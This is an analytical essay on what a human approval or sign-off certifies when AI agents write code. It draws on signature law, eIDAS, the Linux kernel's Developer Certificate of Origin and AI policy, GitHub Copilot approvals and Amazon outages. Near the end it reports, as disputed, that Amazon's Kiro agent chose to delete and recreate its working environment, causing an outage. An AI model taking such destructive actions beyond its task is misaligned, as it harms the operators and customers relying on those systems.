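# What a human signature should certify when an AI agent wrote the work

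## What a signature states and who can give it

A signature is any mark, typed name or cryptographic act by which a person adopts a document or an action as their own. People sign court filings, building designs, company accounts, prescriptions and payments, and others who cannot check the work themselves rely on the signature. Similarly, many software companies require a developer to approve a change to the code, by clicking a button, before it goes live. People increasingly sign work written by an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing code, without a person directing each step.

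Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to rewrite the code that calculates refunds. The agent changes 2,000 lines, and the automated tests pass. The developer reads the agent's summary, opens the three files that look riskiest, finds nothing wrong and presses "approve". Reading every line, at ten seconds a line, would have taken about five and a half hours. The company's system records a name, a time and a green tick. A colleague who has to release the change to customers sees the tick, and so does an auditor a year later who is trying to find out why some refunds were paid twice. Neither can tell from the tick how much the developer read, or whether the developer meant that the code was right or only that it could be released.

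The shop is invented, but the volume of code is realistic. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. The share was in single digits when the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). The filing also put the average daily code per engineer, for the three months to the end of September, at more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer who contributed 50 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute over 2,250. Engineers there increasingly "direct and review", in the filing's words. It is harder to tell how closely they review because, as Montoro points out, the filing does not define a contribution or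 give the share of Claude's code that reaches production without human changes.

### Five things a signer may be stating

The developer's approval is hard to interpret because a signer can mean at least five different things.

| Statement | What the signer states | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where the work came from, and that the signer may submit it | A student signs a cover sheet declaring that the essay is their own |
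| Authority | That the signer consents to the act and is entitled to order it | A parent signs a permission slip for a school trip |
| Checking | What the signer examined, and how | A mechanic initials each line of an inspection sheet |
| Correctness | That the work is true, sound or fit for use | A translator certifies that a translation is accurate |
| Acceptance of responsibility | That the signer will answer for the work, whatever was checked | A guarantor signs for a friend's rent |

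A signature can easily provide one of these without another. A mechanic may measure the brake pads carefully and still miss a cracked hose, so the inspection sheet is truthful but the car is unsafe. The landlord wants a promise to pay and doesn't mind if the guarantor has never seen the flat.

Statements of origin, checking and correctness are true or false at the moment of signing. Accepting responsibility is instead a promise, which the signer can break but which cannot be false in the same way. Authority involves both, because the parent gives consent by signing, but whether that parent had the right to give it is a question of fact. So the developer at the shop could sincerely accept responsibility for 2,000 lines without opening any of them, but could not truthfully claim to have checked them.

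Under formal rules, signatures cover different items from the table. Contributors to the Linux kernel sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, which mainly concerns the right to submit the code. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that a reasonable inquiry was made first. The US Food and Drug Administration requires an electronic signature on the records it regulates to include a statement of its meaning, which the shop's "approve" button lacks.

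A signature can also certify something very narrow and still be useful. A witness to a will watches the person making it sign, then signs too. According to *The Signature in Law*, a history and analysis of signatures, the witness confirms that the other signature is authentic and voluntary. The witness need not have read the will and offers no opinion on whether its terms are wise. The book also lists signatures that acknowledge receipt of something or certify that one record is a true copy of another. A lawyer who certifies a copy of a passport has only compared the two documents, so the certificate is still true if the passport turns out to be a forgery.

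Readers understand a witness's signature because custom settled long ago what it means. Where custom is less settled, they make their own assumptions. *The Signature in Law* describes a "protective function" of handwritten signatures, by which the recipient of a document assumes that the signer affirms its contents and has given them full attention. That was a reasonable assumption about code when a colleague had spent two days on a hundred lines and the reviewer could read them in twenty minutes, but it is a poor one about the refund code.

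The general law of signatures gives the guess little support. *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), a survey by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, lists three main functions of a signature on paper: identifying the signer, giving certainty that this person was personally involved in the signing, and associating the person with the content. Checking the content and certifying that it is correct are not among them. A duty to check has to come from somewhere else, such as a court rule, a licensing statute or an employer's policy, which is why the same person's name means far more on a bridge design than on a parcel receipt. The survey also lists further functions, including showing that a person means to associate themselves with a text that someone else wrote. Signing another's work is therefore nothing new, and a machine's having drafted the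 text does not by itself undermine the signature.

### Handwritten, typed and cryptographic signatures

Handwriting links a signature to a particular person. If that person denies signing, experts can compare the strokes with other samples. But common-law courts stopped requiring handwriting well before computers. In an 1884 decision quoted by UNCITRAL, a court in Victoria treated a signature as "only a mark" and allowed a printed name or a stamp, given proof that the person had applied it or authorised its use. English judges considered a cross in 1838, a signature by a third party in 1891, initials in 1947 and a rubber stamp in 1954, and gave more weight to the person's intention than to the form of the mark. Civil-law countries were often stricter about proof. In France, a cross, a seal or a fingerprint could not replace a signature.

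A name typed at the foot of an email can therefore bind its author as firmly as a handwritten signature, but it is harder to prove who typed it. The proof has to come from other facts, such as whose account sent the email, what that person wrote earlier, and whether they later acted on the message. The developer's click on "approve" is close to a typed name, because the system records the click and the account that was logged in, but not who was using the account.

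A cryptographic, or digital, signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. As UNCITRAL explains, the signer creates signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, often on a smart card or behind a PIN, and others verify them with a public key, which is more widely known. To sign a document, software first reduces it to a short number, called a hash, which in practice changes if even one character of the document does. The software then combines the hash with the private key.

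In a small example of RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the document's hash is 4, the signing software raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If somebody edits the document after signing and its hash becomes 5, the two numbers no longer match. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

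A valid digital signature shows that the person or software that made it could use the private key, and that the content has not changed since. Linking the key to a named person takes further evidence, usually a certificate from a trusted body and some confidence that the owner kept the key safe.

Even then, the signature proves only that a machine used the key. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this argument early, in "Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures" (*Crypto-Gram*, 2000). He noted that he had signed thousands of electronic documents and his computer had done the calculation every time. A rogue program could show him one message and sign another, or steal the key and sign without him. He wrote that it is a small step to assume that the owner entered a key because it was present in a computer, and a much larger one to assume that the owner intended to sign that particular document.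 His remedy was a trusted hand-held device with its own screen and keyboard.

Schneier was worried about malicious software, but the refund code poses a simpler problem that his device would not solve. The device could show that the correct 2,000 lines were available on a screen when the developer pressed the button, but the developer could still have read none of them. With paper, in Schneier's account, a judge at least knows that the signer held the document and has reason to believe that the signer read it, although plenty of people sign leases without reading them. The manner of signing may also affect the signer. *The Signature in Law* cites research by E. Y. Chou suggesting that electronic signing carries a weaker sense of the person's involvement. A button that someone presses thirty times a day is also unlikely to give much warning to take care before committing, which the book counts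 among a signature's purposes.

Lawmakers have mostly wanted electronic signatures to do the job of ink ones, which never required the signer to read the document. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce requires a method that identifies the person and indicates their approval of the information. UNCITRAL also describes a looser test, which requires the signer's "intention in respect of the information". This fits a witness to a will, who intends something by signing but doesn't approve the contents. A person can pass either test without reading what they sign.

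### Electronic signatures and electronic seals in European law

European law draws a line between a person's consent and an organisation's mark of origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), eIDAS for short, defines a signatory as a natural person, that is, a human being, who creates an electronic signature. The creator of an electronic seal is a legal person: a company, public body or other organisation that can hold rights and duties in its own name. The seal's purpose is to ensure the "origin and integrity" of the data. (An engineer's seal on a design is something else, a stamp that belongs to a licensed individual.)

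Until the middle of 2016, organisations could use electronic signatures too, because the earlier directive of 1999 defined a signature as a means of authentication. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers on rules applicable to Trust Services* states that a signature now serves "mainly to express consent" and that an electronic seal is "NOT an eSignature of the legal person". The Commission also recommends internal controls so that only people entitled to act for the organisation can apply its seal.

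The legal effects reflect the same distinction. In the European Union, a "qualified" electronic signature, the grade with the strictest technical requirements, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Data with a qualified electronic seal are presumed to be intact and to come from where they appear to come from. Of the five statements, the seal covers origin, and the signature can add authority. Neither shows that anyone checked the work. If the online shop put a seal on every change its agents produce, recipients would learn only which company the code came from and that it arrived unaltered.

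### Why an AI agent cannot sign

An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so under eIDAS it can create neither an electronic signature nor an electronic seal in its own right. Legislators could change the definitions, but a more practical obstacle is that an agent can't bear the loss when refunds go out twice. A court can order a company to pay, and a regulator can fine it. If the signer is a lawyer or an engineer, a professional body can strike them off its register. An agent has no money or licence, and nobody can sue it. Its operator can switch it off or replace the model, but that doesn't help the shop or its customers.

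An agent therefore cannot accept responsibility. Nor can it have authority in the full sense, because it can act within limits that a person has set, but the consent is that person's. The other three statements are less clear-cut. An agent can report that it ran 412 tests and that all of them passed, and the report may be both true and useful. Like a printout from a laboratory instrument, the report is only as reliable as what produced it. A human attestation also gets some of its weight from what the signer stands to lose if it is false.

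Courts hold companies liable even though they are not human, but a company, unlike an AI system, owns assets and acts through directors and employees who have something to lose themselves. A legislature could perhaps give an AI system a similar status, backed by a compensation fund or compulsory insurance, though neither US nor EU law does so now. If one did, an injured customer would rely on the fund or insurance, and people would still have to decide who pays for it.

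An agent can still hold a key. A company can issue a private key to a piece of software, the software can sign every change it makes, and the signatures will verify exactly as a person's would. If the company has registered the key as the agent's own, the signature shows which system produced the change and that nobody has altered it since. That makes it a good entry in a provenance record, a log of how a piece of work came about.

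If the agent signs with the developer's key, there is a problem, because the signatures on last night's 2,000 lines point to someone who was asleep. For an "advanced" electronic signature, the grade below "qualified", the European Union requires that the signer can, "with a high level of confidence", use the key under their sole control. A key that an agent can use unsupervised hardly meets that standard. The Victorian judges of 1884 faced a simpler version of this problem and asked for proof that a person had applied the stamp or authorised its use. An agent with a borrowed key is like the stamp, so an investigator would want to know who gave it the key and what they allowed it to do.

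## The Linux kernel's sign-off on patches

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs on most web servers and every Android phone. Developers propose changes to it as patches, which are emails that list the lines to add and remove and explain why. The explanation ends with a line such as "Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz", followed by an email address. By adding this line, the developer certifies a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO. The kernel's maintainers, experienced developers who each look after one part of the code, don't accept patches without a sign-off line.

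The practice began because of a lawsuit. In March 2003 the SCO Group, which claimed the rights to the older Unix operating system, sued IBM for at least $1 billion and accused it of putting Unix code into Linux. Kernel developers rebutted many of SCO's public claims about particular lines, but the work was slow. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2004 that it had meant searching mailing-list archives from 1992. He proposed that everyone who wrote or passed on a patch should sign for it, so that its path into the kernel would already be on record if anyone made such a claim again. SCO's case never recovered after a jury found in 2010 that another company, Novell, still owned the Unix copyrights. The kernel kept the sign-off, and many other open-source projects adopted it.

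### The certificate's four clauses

A submitter certifies at least one of the first three clauses, and always the fourth:

- (a) The submitter created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of the submitter's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence allows the submitter to pass on the modified version.
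- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution directly to the submitter, who has not modified it.
- (d) The submitter accepts that the contribution and the sign-off are public and that the project may keep them indefinitely.

Suppose Ana wants to fix a network driver that loses data. If she writes the fix and an agent writes only the tests, clause (a) is clearly true. If the agent writes 60 lines and she rewrites five of them, the words "in part" still cover her. But if she types "fix the data loss" and forwards whatever comes back, whether the clause is true depends on what "created" means. In everyday speech she might call the fix hers, as a photographer does with a picture the camera made. A US copyright lawyer would probably disagree, and the DCO doesn't define the word.

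Clause (b) looks more promising, since the driver is already in the kernel under its licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), so the agent has modified work that Ana is free to modify. However, the patch may also draw on other earlier work. The agent's model was trained on an enormous amount of code, and if 20 of the 60 lines reproduce a competitor's proprietary driver, Ana has no practical way of knowing. Her statement about the licence of earlier work could still be honest, because it is qualified by "to the best of my knowledge", but her unqualified claim under clause (a) to have the right to submit the code would be false.

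Clause (c) exists because several people usually handle a patch. In July 2026, for example, Christian Brauner wrote and signed a small patch to the kernel's documentation. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, added his own sign-off below Brauner's when he sent the patch out for comment. A maintainer who passes on a patch unchanged can rely on the certificate of the person who sent it.

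An agent can't start that chain. Clause (c) requires "some other person" who has already certified the work, and the agent is not a person and has certified nothing. Ana must therefore sign under (a) or (b), as if the work began with her. The maintainers above her can then truthfully sign under (c) even if her certificate was wrong, because they state only that somebody certified the patch to them.

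The DCO is a statement of origin, and none of its four clauses concerns quality. By signing it, Ana does not certify that she checked her fix or that it is correct, and she does not promise to answer for the code later. Her certificate would still be true if she knew that the fix crashes half the machines it runs on.

### What Reviewed-by adds

The kernel uses a separate line, the "Reviewed-by" tag, to record that someone has checked a patch. A developer who offers the tag agrees to the Reviewer's Statement of Oversight, which is also in the kernel's documentation. The reviewer states that they carried out a technical review, passed any concerns back to the submitter and were satisfied with the response. They also state that they believe the patch is worthwhile and free of known problems that would count against including it. In the last clause, they expressly decline to guarantee that the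 code will achieve its purpose or work properly in a given situation.

A Reviewed-by tag is much closer to what people imagine a signature on code means. The reviewer reports having examined the code and gives an opinion, while admitting that it may be wrong. But the tag doesn't record how the reviewer examined the code, and which problems are "known" depends on how hard the reviewer looked. When Corbet circulated Brauner's patch, which changed eight lines of documentation, one developer answered "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and added a Reviewed-by tag. That is ample for a patch of that size. On 2,000 lines of agent-written code, the same tag, much like the online shop's green tick, would leave a reader guessing what had been checked.

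Every kernel patch must carry a Signed-off-by tag, which certifies the patch's origin. A separate tag, usually optional and normally added by someone else, records that the patch was checked. Inside companies, a single approval button often has to certify both the origin and the check.

### From an undisclosed patch to a written rule

The kernel's dispute over AI began with a patch that the kernel developer Sasha Levin had generated with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind coding agents. Levin gave a talk about using LLMs in June 2025, which Corbet (2025) covered in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*. The patch was already in the kernel by then, and its origin surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted it, according to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025). The Developer Certificate of Origin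 (DCO) had not required Levin to disclose the tool.

The argument that followed was partly about trust. David Hildenbrand, a maintainer, feared dealing with contributors who could not explain their own patches and would paste his questions back into the model. Al Viro, another veteran, wanted somebody behind every patch who could withstand "active questioning". A sign-off certifies a patch's origin. Steven Rostedt suggested documenting that it also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it, which would have made signing off close to accepting responsibility for the patch.

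Torvalds was less worried about the tool, and argued in November 2025 that the rule should "not aim to treat AI as anything special at all" (quoted in Zack Brown, *Zack's Kernel News*, 2027). The following month, discussion at the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers, produced a rough consensus. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) summarises it as human accountability for every patch, no purely machine-generated submissions, and disclosure of tools. Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit anyone to enforcing it.

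Levin's patch first put the text in the kernel's README file. Corbet suggested a separate document and said he would apply it "if nobody screams". Some days later he reported that nobody had objected, which served as the formal adoption.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, bars agents from adding Signed-off-by lines because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

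The kernel's policy goes well beyond the DCO, but the certificate didn't change. A submitter who signs without reading the code therefore breaks the policy but may not have certified anything false. Only someone who knows the policy, and not just the DCO, could reasonably take the sign-off on a disclosed AI patch as a sign that a human read it.

Within the project, "full responsibility" mostly means that Ana has to answer questions and repair faults, and will lose the maintainers' trust if she doesn't. The GPL disclaims warranties and, so far as the law allows, liability for damage, so a hospital whose servers crash because of her driver would struggle to recover its losses from her. The disclaimer would not block a claim by a copyright owner whose code she submitted without permission, because it cannot bind someone who never agreed to license the code.

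### The rise and fall of the disclosure tag

The same document introduced a disclosure tag, "Assisted-by", which gave the agent's name and the model version. Within three months, maintainers were arguing about what it was for. Corbet recalled two reasons in a message on 1 July 2026. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, the project could find the commits (changes recorded in the kernel's permanent history) that might be tainted. It could do the same if a model turned out to tend to introduce a certain type of security flaw. Mark Brown remembered a different purpose, helping developers assess patches.

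Brauner objected that model names gave AI companies free advertising and proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet hesitated to apply the change because he did not think setting policy was his role. He also reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding a note on how the model was used. By September the kernel project was asking for the short form, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

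The developer Jeff Layton wanted to remove the requirement altogether. In his patch, he argued that many people ignored the tag, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear use for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied that he needed to know when someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly, but that he didn't care which model it was.

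The tag was a weaker signal than it looked. Hildenbrand pointed out that without a tag he had no idea whether the submitter had used an LLM, and that even with a tag he didn't know how they had used it. Another participant asked how much help should trigger the tag, since the same wording could cover a patch generated from a single prompt and one the submitter had reviewed carefully. Enforcing the tag was even harder. According to a further message, a submitter can deny using an LLM, and even obvious signs of one in a patch are not definite proof.

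At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, maintainers decided to remove the requirement, according to LWN's report, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They still wanted to know how people had made their patches, but agreed that this "does not need to be recorded in the changelog", the description that becomes part of the permanent history. The suggestion was to put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Ryabitsev had argued for that in August 2025.

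Levin posted the removal patch the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported it. OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026) reports that kernel developer Laurent Pinchart, who did not support the patch, argued that a community should state its expectations even if it cannot force everyone to comply. Torvalds replied with some heat that restricting tools made no more sense than banning compilers, and that he expected people to do their best and understand what they were doing.

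Some headlines overstated the decision. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is right that the tag is no longer necessary, but a separate document on generated content still asked for disclosure, as one developer had noted in July. Linuxiac reports that Levin's patch left that document unchanged, so disclosure was still expected, though in a form that is harder to search for.

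I think the change makes sense for reviewers, who read the cover letter when it is useful, but makes later investigations harder. If a court rules in 2029 that a certain model copied protected code, investigators will have to go through old emails to find the affected commits, because they won't be able to search the kernel's history for a tag. That same chore led Torvalds to propose the sign-off. The tag would have helped only with patches whose authors used it, though, and the short form had already dropped the model's name.

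### The rule as it stands

By 5 November 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page no longer had a section on attribution. It still had the ban on agents adding Signed-off-by lines and the same four duties for the human submitter. It also had a detailed procedure for agents that find and fix bugs.

An agent must first try to create a reproducer, a small test that triggers the suspected bug, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It then writes a fix, builds it and verifies it, and must explicitly disclose anything it could not build or test. It also identifies the right maintainers and works out whether the bug is a security vulnerability. It then leaves the result for the human to review, under the document's rule that "the assistant must never send anything itself".

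The procedure gives the agent the fairly demanding job of reporting checks and leaves the decision to submit to the human. This division is sensible. An agent can run a reproducer before and after the fix and report both results, and a maintainer can repeat the test. But it is much harder for anyone else to verify that the human reviewed the agent's work before sending it.

The kernel document's statement that "only humans can legally certify" is partly a point of law. An agent can't certify anything in its own right because it isn't a legal person, but a company can. For instance, the Apache Software Foundation accepts agreements in which a corporation grants rights in its employees' contributions. The kernel's document cites no statute or judgment for limiting certification to humans.

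The ban on an agent typing the line is even more clearly a project rule. Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, adds a Signed-off-by line if the developer includes the option "-s" in a command, so software has been typing sign-offs for years. If Ana reads a patch, decides to certify it and tells her agent to add her name, the general law of signatures would probably treat the agent like a clerk with a rubber stamp, but the kernel project still forbids the agent to add the line.

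The rule makes practical sense because an agent that can add sign-offs will add them to everything, including patches Ana has never seen. The line would then show only how she had configured her software. The rule requires her to add the line herself. It can't guarantee that she thinks about the DCO when she does, and a maintainer who receives the email can't tell whether she or her agent typed it.

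### Whether anyone owns the code

In the United States, copyright protects only work with a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned an image whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. The US Copyright Office has concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the output's author. People can still claim the parts they wrote themselves, and sometimes their selection and arrangement of the rest. In the United Kingdom, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 instead treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

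If Ana forwards an agent's fix unchanged, then, it may have no copyright owner in the United States. That is awkward because the kernel relies on the GPL. This licence lets anyone copy the code on condition that, when they distribute a modified version, they share its source code on the same terms. The condition is enforceable because copying the code without a licence would infringe somebody's copyright. If nobody owns the fix's 60 lines, copying them infringes no copyright, and nobody has rights in them to license.

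The usual reply is that the DCO requires a right to submit, which a person can have without being the author or owner. I find this persuasive about the right to submit. Anyone may submit a public-domain work, and the kernel for years contained a decompression library, XZ Embedded, that its authors had placed in the public domain. So Ana can have the right to submit the fix even if it isn't copyrighted. But that doesn't make her its creator, and someone who reads clause (a) strictly could still object to her signature.

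The blog LPAR argues that, without the tag, nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux came from an AI, so nobody will be able to claim copyright in the kernel and US corporations will be free to close it off. This overstates the danger, because human authors own their code from the moment they write it, and a company that copied the whole kernel would copy millions of lines written long before coding agents existed. The worry is more realistic for a single new driver, whose author might have to prove which parts a person wrote. A record made at the time would help.

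A fix that somebody else already owns is a bigger problem for the signer. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, advises contributors to check that a tool's terms do not restrict its output and that the output contains no copyrighted material from elsewhere. Michal Hocko, a kernel developer, asked in 2025 how maintainers were supposed to know whether a patch met those conditions. Levin replied that this was the purpose of the submitter's sign-off. Corbet observed that submitters are unlikely to be better able to judge than maintainers.

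Levin's answer usefully settles who bears the risk, but Ana still knows no more about the code than she did before. When she writes code herself, she has at least some idea of what she has read and copied. With an agent's output, she can search for matching code and read the vendor's terms, but beyond that she relies on the model not to have reproduced anything important. She can truthfully certify that she knows of no conflicting claim, but clause (a) commits her to more than that.

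### Projects that chose otherwise

The QEMU project, which develops a program that imitates one computer on another, drew the opposite conclusion from the same certificate. Its 2025 policy declined contributions known or suspected to contain AI-generated content. The project reasoned that the licence status of such output is unsettled, so it was unclear how contributors could honestly certify it under the DCO. The policy left room for change as the law developed. Both QEMU and the kernel project recognise this uncertainty, but they disagree about how much of it a signer may accept.

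The Gentoo and NetBSD operating-system projects had already restricted AI-generated contributions in 2024. Gentoo's council banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted", its existing term for code with a doubtful licence, and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. NetBSD's rule puts the burden of proof on the contributor, whereas the kernel accepts the contributor's signature.

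Debian, which combines Linux and thousands of other programs into a complete operating system, voted in August 2026 to allow AI-assisted contributions, making disclosure optional but quality mandatory, according to a report cited by TNW. At the time, TNW described this policy as nearly the opposite of the kernel's approach. Two months later, the kernel had moved much closer to Debian's policy.

A ban avoids the difficulty with the certificate only if people obey it. QEMU and Gentoo have the same problem that made the kernel's tag fail, which is proving that a contributor used AI, and a ban also gives contributors a reason to hide that they did. But it lets a maintainer reject an obviously generated patch in one sentence, without first finding something wrong with it. That may matter more to a small team of volunteers than perfect compliance.

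### Volume, workload and what the tags missed

While the kernel's tags were in use, Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, which implies roughly 14,000 commits. For Linux 7.3, Levin counted 18,533 commits up to the seventh test version, of which about 10%, or some 1,850, were tagged. The two counts cover different parts of the release cycle. Even if they covered the same part, a higher share could mean that developers were using AI more or just that more of them had learned about the tag.

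There is better evidence that AI was creating work. In May 2026 Torvalds complained that AI-generated bug reports were overwhelming the kernel's security mailing list with duplicates, according to Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel*. TNW reports that on 9 August he called an unusually large late test version of Linux 7.2 the new normal and attributed many of its fixes to AI review tools. A month later the second test version of 7.3, usually a quiet one, contained 615 commits from 292 contributors. Torvalds joked that everyone would blame AI whether or not it was the cause.

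AI tools that review code create a different burden from those that write it. A bot called Sashiko now comments on patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. Fuad Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, explains that it finds real bugs but also reports nonexistent ones in difficult parts of the kernel, for instance by citing a hardware detail that doesn't exist. These false reports are plausible enough that maintainers have to spend time disproving them. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that developers run several models on each patch to filter out such errors.

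By November, the kernel's BPF subsystem was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. A report with a working fix attached is generally less trouble for maintainers than a report alone. Someone still has to review the fix, and even expert supervision can miss mistakes. In October, Torvalds posted a series of ten patches that Anthropic's Claude Code had written under his direction. Slashdot, quoting The New Stack, reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first.

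The tags could measure very little of this. They missed undisclosed use, and they did not distinguish a patch written entirely by an agent from one where the agent had tidied a few lines. They also appeared only on commits that maintainers had accepted, so the kernel's history did not show the time maintainers spent on generated patches they rejected.

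## Approving agent-written code inside companies

At most companies that write software, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request rather than emailing a patch. A pull request is a page on a service such as GitHub that shows the change line by line, along with test results and colleagues' comments. Someone then presses a button to merge the change into the company's main copy of the code, and customers may be using it within the hour.

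A company can set its code-hosting service to block a merge until one or more reviewers have pressed "approve". GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests that they opened themselves, so a required approval enforces separation of duties. Bookkeepers applied this principle long before programmers did. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice shouldn't also pay it. Separating duties makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it also gives honest employees a reader who doesn't share all their assumptions.

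Unlike a developer who adds the Linux kernel's Signed-off-by line, a reviewer who approves code inside a company does not agree to a standard text. A company may define what approval means in a policy, but many leave it to habit. If approved code fails, customers generally bring claims against the company. The reviewer answers to the employer and at worst is fired.

### Who the author is when an agent writes the code

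In the refund example, the developer gave the agent its instruction and then approved the 2,000 lines it wrote. If only the agent counts as the author, this satisfies the rule that author and approver must differ. But a dishonest developer could tell the agent to send one refund in a thousand to their own bank account and then approve the code, with no accomplice. An honest developer who forgot, when writing the instruction, that the shop refunds gift cards differently would probably forget it again when reviewing the code. It makes more sense to treat whoever gave the instruction as an author too, because they can review the agent's code fairly independently but not their own instruction.

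GitHub applies much the same reasoning to its own agent, Copilot, which opens pull requests under its own name. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user whose review Copilot requests can approve the change, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must also approve. The rule was stricter in 2025, when GitHub did not let people who had assigned a task to Copilot approve the resulting pull request at all. Under either version, if the shop required an approval, the developer's tick alone could not have released the refund code.

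Many developers instead run an agent on their own computer and open the pull request from their own account. GitHub then treats the developer as the author, so the usual ban on approving one's own work applies. Either way, a second person has to approve the pull request, even if they don't read the code.

That is no longer true everywhere. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since 1 September 2026, administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone changes the code after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. With the option on, in a repository (a project's store of code) that requires one approval, an employee could ask an agent for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without anyone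 else having seen it. An AI reviewer can't be bribed, but it also can't lose its job for a mistake, and it may miss a cleverly hidden theft.

GitHub also requires a different kind of approval before Copilot's code runs. Automated jobs called workflows test each change, and some can use passwords or other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the company treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a human has to press "Approve and run workflows" first. That click authorizes the code to run, but the person may have no view yet on whether the code is right. Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to turn this step off, because waiting for the click delays the test results.

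### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

In early March 2026 Amazon's online shop failed several times. The worst outage, on 5 March, lasted nearly six hours and reportedly lost Amazon 6.3 million orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* drew on a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

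Amazon disputes both parts of this. It says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to its own systems, which let one person's error spread too far. It also says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's sign-off. According to Amazon, the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that by the time of the meeting the document no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

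It is therefore unclear whether the rule ever took effect. The note could have described a plan that Amazon dropped or that managers explained badly. A broader measure is better supported. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "reset" covering about 335 of the most critical retail systems, during which engineers needed extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. Such a measure can apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

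A rule based on how critical a system is also seems better than one based on whether AI helped with the change. Amazon would know which systems handle payments, but it would often have to take an engineer's word on whether AI had helped, which is why the kernel's disclosure tag failed. Where agents write most of the code, a rule covering "any AI-assisted change" would soon leave nearly every change waiting for a small group of senior staff.

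The reported sentence also doesn't specify what the senior engineer must do before signing. A senior engineer could truthfully say they had signed off after reading only the changed lines, but they might not notice that the reasoning behind those lines came from an outdated wiki unless they asked "how do you know this?"

In December 2025 a cost calculator at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make changes, and that the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon instead blamed a misconfigured role, which gave someone broader permissions than intended, and introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves access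 to live systems gives permission to act, but can hardly vouch for code or commands that haven't been written yet.

### What happened to review at one company

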